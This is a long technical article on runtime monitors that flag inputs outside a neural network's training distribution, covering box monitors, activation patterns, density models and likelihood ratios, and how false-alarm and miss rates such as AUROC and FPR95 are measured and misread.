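# Runtime monitors that stop a learned system outside its training experience

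## What an envelope monitor does and how its errors are counted

An interlock is a safety device that prevents a machine from operating unless stated conditions hold. On an industrial press with a hinged guard, for example, opening the guard trips a switch that cuts the power, and the press cannot restart until the guard is back in place. The switch detects whether the guard is open, not whether someone's hand is under the press. This works because an open guard is a good enough sign of danger, a cheap switch can detect it reliably, and cutting the power makes the press safe.

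Engineers have been trying to build a similar device for learned systems. These are programs, mostly neural networks, that get their behaviour from training examples and not from rules a programmer wrote. They tend to do well on inputs like their training examples and worse on others, but their output can look equally confident in both cases. An envelope monitor is a component that estimates at run time whether a learned system is still within its training experience, and triggers a fallback if it is not. The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where it means the range of speeds, heights and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely.

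The analogy with the press is imperfect. An envelope monitor has to estimate whether an input is unfamiliar, because no switch can detect this directly, so it will sometimes stop the system unnecessarily and sometimes fail to stop it when it should. Stopping the software also doesn't by itself make a car in the fast lane safe, as stopping a press does. Whether an envelope monitor is worth having depends on how often it makes each error and on what happens after the alarm.

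### From input to fallback

For example, a car might have a forward camera and a network trained on footage of daytime streets to label each object in view as a car, a truck or a pedestrian. Each new frame goes to both the network and the monitor. The monitor computes a single number, the score, from either the frame itself or the network's internal response to it. A higher score means the frame is less like the training set. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which starts the fallback. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for such detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write this rule as G(x) = 1 (alarm) if S(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise, where x is the input, S is the score and λ is the threshold.

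The monitor checks for unfamiliarity because the car has no correct answer against which to check for mistakes directly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that a perception system has no access to the truth while it runs; if another instrument could reliably report whether the object ahead was a pedestrian, nobody would need the network. The monitor must therefore use indirect evidence, such as a conflicting reading from a second sensor, an object that vanishes between two frames, or a strange pattern inside the network.

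The scores fall into four broad families:

- A bounding-region score checks whether the network's internal numbers stay within the ranges that the training examples produced.
- A density score comes from a second model, which has learned how probable different inputs are, and it rises as the input becomes less probable.
- An uncertainty score measures how unsure the network is, for instance through low confidence in its top label or through disagreement among several networks with the same task.
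- A feature-distance score measures how far the input lies from the training examples in terms of features, the numbers a network computes in an inner layer, usually the last before its output.

Developers choose the threshold with calibration data, which are ordinary examples kept out of training. They commonly set it so that 95% of these examples score below it. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) use a more permissive rule for one of their detectors, setting the threshold at the highest score of any held-out ordinary example. For some aircraft and drone interlocks, developers choose the threshold to obtain a statistical guarantee. Whatever the rule, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that, at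 the extreme, a monitor rejecting every input makes the network perfectly safe but useless.

Papers on these monitors discuss the fallback much less than the score. Bensalem and colleagues mention switching from the advanced controller to a basic one, or ignoring the alarm when the error would not affect the system's decision. In the standard survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues have the driving system hand control to the human driver. These options are not always available. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a highway cannot pause its perception until the images look normal again.

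### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For the car, another frame from a daytime street is in-distribution. A frame can be OOD in two quite different ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates with a bicycle and with nightfall.

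The bicycle belongs to a novel class, which means the right answer is not among the answers the model can give. The network can only choose between car, truck and pedestrian, so any label it gives the bicycle is wrong. Nightfall is a covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves the right answer unchanged. The network may well still label a pedestrian correctly at night. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, a covariate shift changes the distribution of X but not the rule that leads from X to Y, while a novel class adds a value of Y that training never included.

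Researchers and safety engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a car's monitor should raise an alarm at night. Yang and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection looks only for novel classes, on the grounds that a good classifier should cope with changes in appearance. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a developer may want the model to reject anything that departs from the training data. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted pictures as in-distribution, since a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. Under that definition an alarm at nightfall is a false alarm, although an engineer who has never tested the car in the dark would count it as correct.

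Detectors do not make this distinction well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods of the time were meant to find novel classes but relied heavily on covariate shift, so they tended to reject familiar objects that merely looked different.

Some unfamiliar situations do not show up in any single input. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, whose controller had learned by trial and error, and disturbed the lander in nine ways. Several detectors were good at spotting corrupted observations. They had much more trouble when observations arrived late or the craft began to respond differently to its controls, since these changes may be visible only across a sequence of readings.

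### False alarms and misses

A miss is an input that should have raised an alarm but didn't. A false alarm is an alarm that should not have been raised. The literature uses two standards for when an alarm should be raised. In OOD benchmarks, any alarm on an in-distribution input is false. For someone running the machine, an alarm is false if the system would have handled the input correctly. The same alarm can therefore be false by one standard and not by the other.

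Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to locate the runway in synthetic pictures of a landing approach and fitted it with a simple out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor. The monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and quantity of edges, and rejected the picture if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. They then added artificial fog to the pictures. In the thickest fog, the monitor rejected 95% of the pictures and the network failed on 29%. A benchmark that counts fog as OOD would score the monitor highly, even though the network got about 70% of the rejected pictures right.

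Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare in practice. That seems too generous. Fog may be rare over a year, but when it occurs it covers every frame of the approach, so the monitor would withdraw the runway detector for the whole landing.

Their way of counting is still the more useful one for a machine that has to work. They report three shares of all pictures: the safety gain (the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the picture), the residual hazard (wrong, but accepted) and the availability cost (right, but rejected). On 2,212 ordinary test pictures without added fog or noise, the network was wrong about 20% of the time. They combined the OOD monitor with a check of the aircraft's position and attitude, and with a bounding-region monitor on the network's internal numbers. Together the three caught just under half of the errors but needlessly rejected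 31% of all the pictures, so fewer than one in four rejections was warranted.

Needless stops can reduce safety as well as inconvenience operators. An interlock that keeps stopping the work gives operators a reason to bypass it, and accident reports on interlocked industrial machines often describe an operator who had deliberately done so.

### AUROC and FPR95

Research papers on these monitors mostly report two summary figures, and both need some care.

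The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs rejected as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Suppose three daytime frames score 1, 2 and 4, and three frames with bicycles score 3, 5 and 6. The bicycle frame scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

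AUROC depends heavily on which OOD inputs the tester picks. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, against an easy and a hard group of OOD pictures. The best detection score that required no retraining reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the easy group and 0.78 on the hard one. The simplest score, the network's confidence in its top label, reached 0.85 and 0.76. Years of research had therefore improved detection substantially on the easy pictures but very little on the hard ones.

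AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a machine in service uses only one. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines what this means for detectors of unusual events in surveillance video at 10 frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour. The detectors had AUROCs from 0.7 to 0.9, which many papers would present as respectable. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the anomalous frames, the median detector gave 26,406 false alarms an hour, even when its training and test footage came from the same data set.

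The second figure, FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate), does fix a threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) sets out the usual definition, in which the positive inputs are the in-distribution ones. A true positive is then an ordinary input that the monitor accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it also accepts. So the benchmark fixes the false alarm rate at 5% and reports the rate of misses. If a monitor accepts 950 of 1,000 daytime frames and, at the same threshold, 300 of 1,000 frames with bicycles, its FPR95 is 30%, meaning that it missed 30% of the bicycle frames. Most people who read "false positive rate" in a safety document would take it to mean the rate of false alarms, which here is 5% by construction and doesn't measure the monitor's quality.

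Some researchers use the name FPR95 for the reverse measure. Hendrycks and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat the OOD inputs as positive, and so do Zhang and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another's figures while switching between the two definitions without saying so. The first definition, the share of OOD inputs accepted, is still in use, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), and FPR95 always has that meaning below.

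### What a 5% false-alarm rate means in service

The 5% false-alarm rate is a convention for comparing methods, and nobody proposes it for a real car. At 10 frames a second, the car's camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. If the manufacturer would tolerate one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, the limit would be one in 36 million frames, or about 3 in 100 million. That is more than a million times lower than the benchmark's rate.

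This calculation treats frames as independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so false alarms usually come in bursts. If a typical burst lasts five seconds, or 50 frames, the 1,800 alarms an hour form only 36 separate episodes, and the manufacturer's target relaxes to about 1.4 false alarms per million frames, which is still far below 5%. Correlation also makes missed detections more serious. If the monitor misses the bicycle in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so ten frames a second give it fewer than ten independent chances to detect the bicycle.

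One remedy is to wait for evidence to build up. The cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and which Mittag and colleagues include among their detectors, keeps a running total. At each step it adds the current score, subtracts the score's ordinary average and a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If the ordinary average is 1, the allowance 0.5 and the alarm level 5, a single odd frame with a score of 4 raises the total from zero to 2.5, and five frames with average scores bring it back to zero. In a steady run of frames with scores of 3, each frame adds 1.5, so the total passes the alarm level on the fourth.

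Combining evidence over successive frames delays the alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this with a different statistic in a driving simulation and got very few false alarms with a delay of under 20 frames, or one second. At motorway speed, a car travels about 30 metres in one second. Cheng and colleagues warn that if the delay is too long, even full braking will not prevent a collision.

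The rarity of OOD inputs causes a separate problem that no amount of smoothing removes. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is truly OOD, and the monitor catches 95% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs it raises, on average, 0.95 genuine alarms and 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 530 is genuine. A person who has to respond to every alarm will soon stop believing them. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 while the monitor still caught 95% of OOD inputs.

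Benchmark results don't show this because test sets contain a much higher proportion of OOD inputs than the world does. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ordinary ones, and at that ratio about four in five of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. AUROC does not change with the ratio. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which started much of this research, cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is far more common than the other.

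If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent trials, a statistician's rule of thumb puts its false-alarm rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The ImageNet test of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 ordinary pictures, so a result with no false alarms would establish a rate below about 1 in 15,000. To show fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours of ordinary driving without one, which is expensive but feasible. Misses are harder to measure, since nobody can collect a fair sample of the situations that the training data left out. Testers use stand-ins, such as pictures from another data set, and the miss rate they publish applies only to those stand-ins.

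## Bounding regions: boxes drawn around a network's inner activity

Each neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, outputs a single number for each input. The simplest bounding-region monitor records the lowest and highest value that each neuron produced on the training set, and raises an alarm when a neuron's output leaves that range. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) built a complete monitor on this idea and tested it on four sets of images. Their monitor is fast and works on a network that someone else has trained. Its rule is simple enough that anyone can estimate its false-alarm rate on paper, which is rare among these methods.

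### How the box monitor works

To build the monitor, a developer runs the trained network over its training set again and records the output of every neuron in one or more layers near the end. Henzinger and colleagues chose late layers because they expect inputs of the same class to produce similar outputs there. The developer keeps only the inputs that the network classified correctly, sorts them by class, and splits each class into clusters of similar examples. The clustering program keeps adding clusters until one more would improve the fit by less than a chosen fraction. For each cluster, the monitor stores the minimum and maximum output of each neuron. These ranges form a rectangle for two neurons and an 84-dimensional box for 84 neurons. Storing the 84-dimensional box takes only 168 numbers, regardless of how many examples are in the cluster.

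The network predicts a class for each new input, and the monitor checks whether the neurons' outputs lie inside any of that class's boxes. If they don't, the monitor replaces the prediction with "don't know".

The paper's worked example has two neurons and two classes. Five training examples of one class produced the pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box for that class is [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.39]. If the network assigns a new input to this class and the neurons output (0.03, 0.35), the monitor accepts the input. If they output (0.06, 0.35), the monitor rejects it, because the first neuron never went above 0.04 on the training examples of this class. The other class has the box [0.30, 0.52] by [0.45, 0.51]. The monitor rejects an input at (0.40, 0.48) if the network assigns it to the first class, even though the point is inside the second class's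 box.

### Detection, false alarms and cost

Henzinger and colleagues created novel classes by withholding some classes from training. They used datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of everyday things (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained networks on the first k classes, for many values of k, and tested them on images from all classes. They counted a false alarm when the monitor rejected a correct prediction.

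Unlike the box monitor, the main baseline relies on the network's confidence, rejecting any prediction with confidence below 0.9 or 0.99. It did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because the network tended to label unfamiliar pictures with confidence near 1.

In 2021, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues retested the box monitor on the same four image collections, alongside their own variant, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. The plotted detection rates for the two monitors range from roughly 10% to 90% on CIFAR-10, depending on how many classes the network knew, but stay above about 85% on traffic signs. The share of alarms that were false reached around 60% on digits and around 90% on CIFAR-10. That share partly reflects the test design, since only a tenth of the pictures are novel when a network knows nine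 of the ten classes. Still, Hashemi and colleagues concede that both monitors sometimes detect too little or raise too many false alarms for industrial use.

Widening the boxes reduces false alarms. For a digit network with five known classes, Henzinger and colleagues found that widening every range by 9% removed all false alarms on the test set. In the worked example, this would raise the first neuron's upper limit from 0.04 to about 0.042, so the monitor would still reject the input at 0.06. The result is limited evidence that 9% would be enough for new inputs, because they found that figure using the test digits. Only about 5,000 of those digits were from known classes, as many images as the car's camera takes in about eight minutes.

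The researchers started with looser boxes for traffic signs because most of the classes had fewer than 1,000 training pictures, too few for the ranges to stabilize. They used fewer, larger clusters and then widened every box by 10%.

The checks take very little time. On a laptop, checking 10,000 digits took 2.1 seconds on average and 12,630 traffic signs took 9.2 seconds, which is under a millisecond per picture. The slowest step was clustering the training data, which a developer does only once and which took under four minutes for each collection.

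### What the two propositions guarantee

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their monitor. First, it always accepts an input that was used to build it, because the boxes enclose those examples. Second, if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them, the monitor accepts every correct prediction. Any input it then rejects does not belong to the predicted class.

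Both propositions are about false alarms, and neither limits how many novel inputs the monitor misses. If a novel input keeps every neuron within range, the monitor accepts it. More training data would not correct this, because it can only enlarge the existing boxes. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest running a second kind of detector alongside the monitor. They tried adding the confidence rule but found no combination that did better.

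A developer also cannot easily tell whether the boxes have converged. To imitate convergence, the researchers added the test pictures of known classes to the monitor's training data and then tested it on those same pictures. The false alarms disappeared, but the first proposition guarantees this, so the result doesn't show how quickly boxes converge in practice. Detection of novel classes often barely fell, which is more informative because it shows that the boxes could grow somewhat without enclosing many of the novelties.

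### How many false alarms to expect from finite data

Before the boxes converge, an ordinary input will sometimes set a new record for one of the neurons. A short calculation shows how often. Take a single neuron and a box built from n training examples, and add one new input from the same source. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), and it is the smallest with the same probability. It therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/(n + 1). If the box covers d neurons that vary independently, the new input stays within all the ranges with probability (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d, and the false-alarm rate is

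1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d.

The traffic-sign network has 84 neurons in its last hidden layer. With 999 training examples, each neuron leaves its range 0.2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 84 does so is about 15.5%. With 5,000 examples, that chance falls to about 3.3%. Clustering raises it, because each box is built from fewer examples. If a developer splits 1,000 examples into five clusters of 200, an ordinary input has about a 57% chance of falling outside its own cluster's box, though it may land in a neighbouring one. Traffic signs therefore needed fewer clusters and wider boxes, because their classes are small.

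The 15.5% figure assumes that the neurons are independent, but neurons in the same layer often respond to the same things. If all 84 rose and fell together, they would behave like a single neuron and the rate would be 0.2%. However the neurons are related, the rate cannot exceed 84 times 0.2%, or 16.8%, so 15.5% is close to the worst case. Many networks also replace negative values with zero, so a neuron that output zero in training cannot go below its training minimum. This can reduce the rate by up to about half.

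For large n, the formula is close to 2d/n. The car manufacturer in the previous section could tolerate about 1.4 false alarms per million frames. With 84 independent neurons, meeting that limit would take around 120 million training examples for every box. More data alone will not make a strict box monitor usable in a car, so the developer has to widen the boxes or relax the rule.

### Why a tighter region does not work

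A region that followed the training data more closely than a box would contain fewer novel inputs. An obvious candidate is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the training examples and the straight line between any two of its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the examples.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often ordinary test pictures fall inside the hull of the training pictures. They randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features of a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test pictures lay inside the hull. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30, even though the hull enclosed a million training pictures. A monitor that rejected everything outside the training hull in those 30 features would reject 99% of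 ordinary test pictures.

They also cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 52 billion for 84 dimensions. A box is much looser than a hull, so the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

Networks classify many of these test pictures correctly, so being outside the hull does not show that a network will fail on a picture. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that image classification requires going beyond the hull, even with 64 features, but describes the distance as limited. A monitor might therefore use an enlarged hull, an idea that *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses for models used inside optimisation problems.

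Henzinger and colleagues tightened the boxes more modestly, using "octagons" that add limits on each pair of neurons. On digits, boxes in four layers detected more novelties than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The extra layers gave the boxes an advantage, but the result suggests that a developer gains more by monitoring additional layers than by refining the shape.

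### The empty corners

A loose region contains a lot of empty space. In the worked example, an input at (0.04, 0.39), the top right corner of the box, passes even though the nearest training example is 0.04 away. An input at (0.041, 0.30) fails even though a training example is only 0.001 away.

The problem grows quickly with the number of neurons. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so one with 84 neurons has about 2 × 10^25, and training examples can occupy only a tiny fraction of them. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined 1,000 empty corners of a digit monitor that watched 40 neurons. They sampled ten points from each corner, all of which the monitor would have accepted, and fed them into the rest of the network, which labelled many of them with high confidence. They then retrained the layers after the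 monitored one so that such points gave each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, and accuracy on ordinary test digits stayed at 98.8%.

It is less clear how often a real picture would produce the neuron values they sampled. The same researchers altered a picture of a 1 so that its neuron values fell in an empty corner and the network read it as a 4. But they found it hard to reach a particular corner when the corner regions were small.

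Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program cannot do certain things, is another way to deal with empty corners. A second group of researchers developed box monitors independently because they needed them for such proofs, according to a 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues. Proving something about every possible camera image is too hard. It is much easier to prove that the remaining layers never produce a particular dangerous output for any values inside the box. The monitor then checks at run time that the values are inside the box. Such a proof covers the corners too, but only for outputs that someone can name as dangerous in advance. For example, it could rule out a sharp turn of the steering wheel, but could not show that the object ahead is a pedestrian.

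A developer can also shrink the empty space by using smaller clusters. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, trained a network on digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. With large clusters, the monitor raised very few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures. It caught more of them with smaller clusters, but if the clusters shrink until each box holds a single example, the monitor is useless. They also drew a second set of boxes around inputs that the network had misclassified in training, and set the monitor to output "uncertain" where the two sets overlapped. The best layer to watch differed between data sets, and they found no general rule for choosing it. *Monitizer* (2024), a software tool with a library of 19 monitors, automates this kind of tuning for whatever objective the user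 specifies.

### Tolerating a few odd neurons

Under the strict rule, one neuron out of 84 can stop the system. If the monitor instead rejected an input only when at least two neurons left their ranges, the false-alarm rate would drop from 15.5% to about 1.3%, assuming 999 training examples and independent neurons. Real neurons tend to go out of range together, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

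The box monitor's predecessor had a similar tolerance. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron was on (above zero) or off, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a string of 40 ones and zeros. For each class, the monitor stores every string produced by correctly classified training examples. It raises an alarm if a new string differs from every stored string for the predicted class in more than a set number of positions. They tested it on ordinary pictures of digits and traffic signs, but for the traffic signs they built a monitor only for the stop sign.

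| Pictures | Differences allowed | Pictures that raised an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

As the tolerance rises, the monitor raises fewer alarms and they are more often correct, but it misses more errors. The digit network misread 1.19% of the pictures. Multiplying the two percentages in each row and dividing by this error rate gives the share of errors caught, which is about 69% for the strictest monitor and 16% for the loosest. The stop-sign figures rest on very little data. They are consistent with a test of 240 pictures, in which case the final 54.54% would mean that six of eleven alarms flagged real errors.

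The monitor raises an alarm only when a pattern is new, and the researchers argue that this should make it easier to certify than a statistical monitor. But with no tolerance, about nine in ten of the new patterns came from pictures that the network had classified correctly.

Storing on/off patterns also took a lot of memory. Henzinger and colleagues ran out on a computer with 8 gigabytes when they tried the method on a layer of 84 neurons. Later researchers avoided this by storing the patterns in plain arrays on a graphics processor. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) generalises both on/off patterns and boxes by recording which of several intervals each neuron's value falls in.

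Hashemi and colleagues tested the box monitor against a variant that gives each neuron a range of two standard deviations on either side of its average for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if too few neurons are within range. At similar false-alarm rates, the variant mostly matched or beat the box monitor, with the clearest gain on CIFAR-10. This is a little surprising, since it uses only one range per neuron and class and ignores clusters.

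Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, return to counting how many monitored values lie outside their ranges. The score is the lowest count among the predicted class's boxes, so an input inside any of them scores zero. Because the score has many levels, a developer can set the threshold with calibration data, which the original yes-or-no rule did not allow. They also monitor earlier layers, which respond to small patches of the picture, by recording how widely and how strongly each pattern detector responds across the picture. They report strong detection on several image benchmarks from the OpenOOD collection.

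### Boxes for street scenes

Each picture in these tests showed a single object. A picture from a car's camera shows dozens, so the monitor has no single predicted class whose boxes it could check. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) gave each neuron one range for street scenes in general, instead of one per class. They used 500 training pictures from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, to set the ranges, and 100 more to set the alarm threshold. The monitor raises an alarm when a picture puts more neurons out of range than about 95% of those 100 pictures did.

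On 100 new Cityscapes pictures, the better of their two monitors raised 3 false alarms. It flagged all 100 pictures from KITTI, another collection of driving scenes from a German city, and all 100 from a data set made by Audi. It flagged 91 of 100 Cityscapes pictures with moderate random noise, but only 7 with weaker noise that a person can barely see, hardly more than with no noise. The researchers consider this acceptable because the network still found the large objects, but they also report that the weak noise made the network detect far fewer objects.

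On these figures, the monitor would stop a car that had switched to KITTI's cameras, whether or not the network worked well with them. It would usually let the car keep driving when sensor noise hid the smaller objects.

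## Density: generative models that rate foreign images as more likely than their own

A density score should do better than a box monitor, which treats every point inside the box alike, including corners with no training data. A second model learns p(x), the probability density of the training data, which is high where training examples are close together and low where they are sparse. The monitor raises an alarm when p(x) is too low. The density model needs no labels and no access to the internals of the network it protects. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994, but estimating the density of data as large as images became practical only with deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data.

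### The house-number experiment

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on three kinds of generative model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Glow is a normalizing flow, a reversible function that turns a picture into something like random noise and gives an exact density. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder compresses the picture into a short code and gives an approximate density. The researchers trained each model on one image collection, then compared its densities for new pictures from that collection with those for pictures from another.

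The results for Glow are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, new pictures | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, new pictures | 2.958 |
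| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

In both cases the foreign pictures had the higher density. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits. A typical house-number picture therefore had roughly 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. A picture of a single flat colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per value.

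PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder also rated the foreign images as more likely than their own. So did Glow when trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help. The house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped either.

A monitor that used these densities to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures would do worse than chance. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an AUROC of 0.095 with a later version of PixelCNN, which means the model gave the house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 picture in about nine pairs out of ten. Flagging high-density images instead would not work in general, because a Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density.

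### Simple pictures get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to how much the pictures vary. The two collections have similar average colours at each pixel, but the house numbers stay closer to that average. The variances in the three colour channels, summed over all pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If the log-density falls in every direction away from the average picture, the collection that stays closer to it will score higher. An approximate calculation for a restricted version of Glow predicts that the house numbers will score higher whatever parameter values training produces.

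The researchers also found that making pictures greyer, which moves every pixel towards the middle of its range, raised their density. Fog has a similar effect on a car's view of the street, so a monitor that relied on raw density might rate a foggy street as more ordinary than a clear one.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute these ratings to visual complexity more generally. Each pixel in a smooth picture is easy to predict from the others, whatever the picture shows. More recent work has found the same preference for simple pictures in many architectures. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that models still ranked simple pictures above complex ones after being retrained on only the tenth of the training pictures with the lowest density, and even on a single picture.

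### Why the densest point is almost never sampled

It may seem odd that the CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a high density but never generates one. A standard example shows how this is possible. Take 1,000 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and treat them as one point x in 1,000 dimensions. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 − 500 log(2π),

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where ‖x‖ = 0. But ‖x‖² is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is almost always near 1,000, and samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre. The log-density there is 500 nats lower (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm), which means that the centre is about 10^217 times as dense as the places where samples actually fall.

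Samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions almost never land near the centre, where density is highest, because that region has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by 2^1,000, or about 10^301, and the higher density does not make up for that. The chance that a sample lands within half the usual distance of the centre is below 1 in 10^138. A monitor that raises an alarm only when density is low would still accept the centre as the most normal input.

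Samples fall in a region that information theorists call the typical set. It contains the inputs whose −log p(x) is within a small margin ε of its average, H, the entropy of the distribution. In the example, the typical set is a thin shell with a radius of about 31.6. About 95% of samples have a log-density within 44 nats of the average, while the centre's is 500 nats above it. A typicality monitor would therefore reject the centre because its density is too high.

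### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the units do. Suppose a pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1 with density 2x. A bright pixel at 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and a dark one at 0.1 has 0.2, so the dark pixel looks more unusual. If the camera stores x² instead, no information is lost, but every brightness has a density of 1. If it stores x³, the density becomes 2/(3x), which is 0.74 for the bright pixel and 6.7 for the dark one. The bright pixel now looks more unusual, although the pixels are the same and both density functions are correct.

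Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that for essentially any ranking of inputs, there is a reversible change of coordinates that makes the densities follow it. They also prove, in a result that covers typicality, that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier even if the overall distribution has to stay the same. A density threshold is therefore meaningful only relative to how the data are recorded, which engineers usually choose for other reasons.

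### Likelihood ratios

A change of coordinates does not affect the ratio of two densities, because it multiplies both by the same factor. Ren and colleagues used such a ratio to remove the influence of uninformative background. They had noticed that the density of a clothing picture depended heavily on how many of its pixels were black, and that the density of a stretch of bacterial DNA depended on its share of the letters G and C.

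One method is to train two models, one on the ordinary data and the other, the background model, on copies with some of the values replaced at random, typically 10% to 20%. The noise destroys the shapes but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. The score is log p(x) under the first model minus log p(x) under the second, and a low score triggers the alarm. With clothing as the training data and digits as the foreign input, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the foreign input, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

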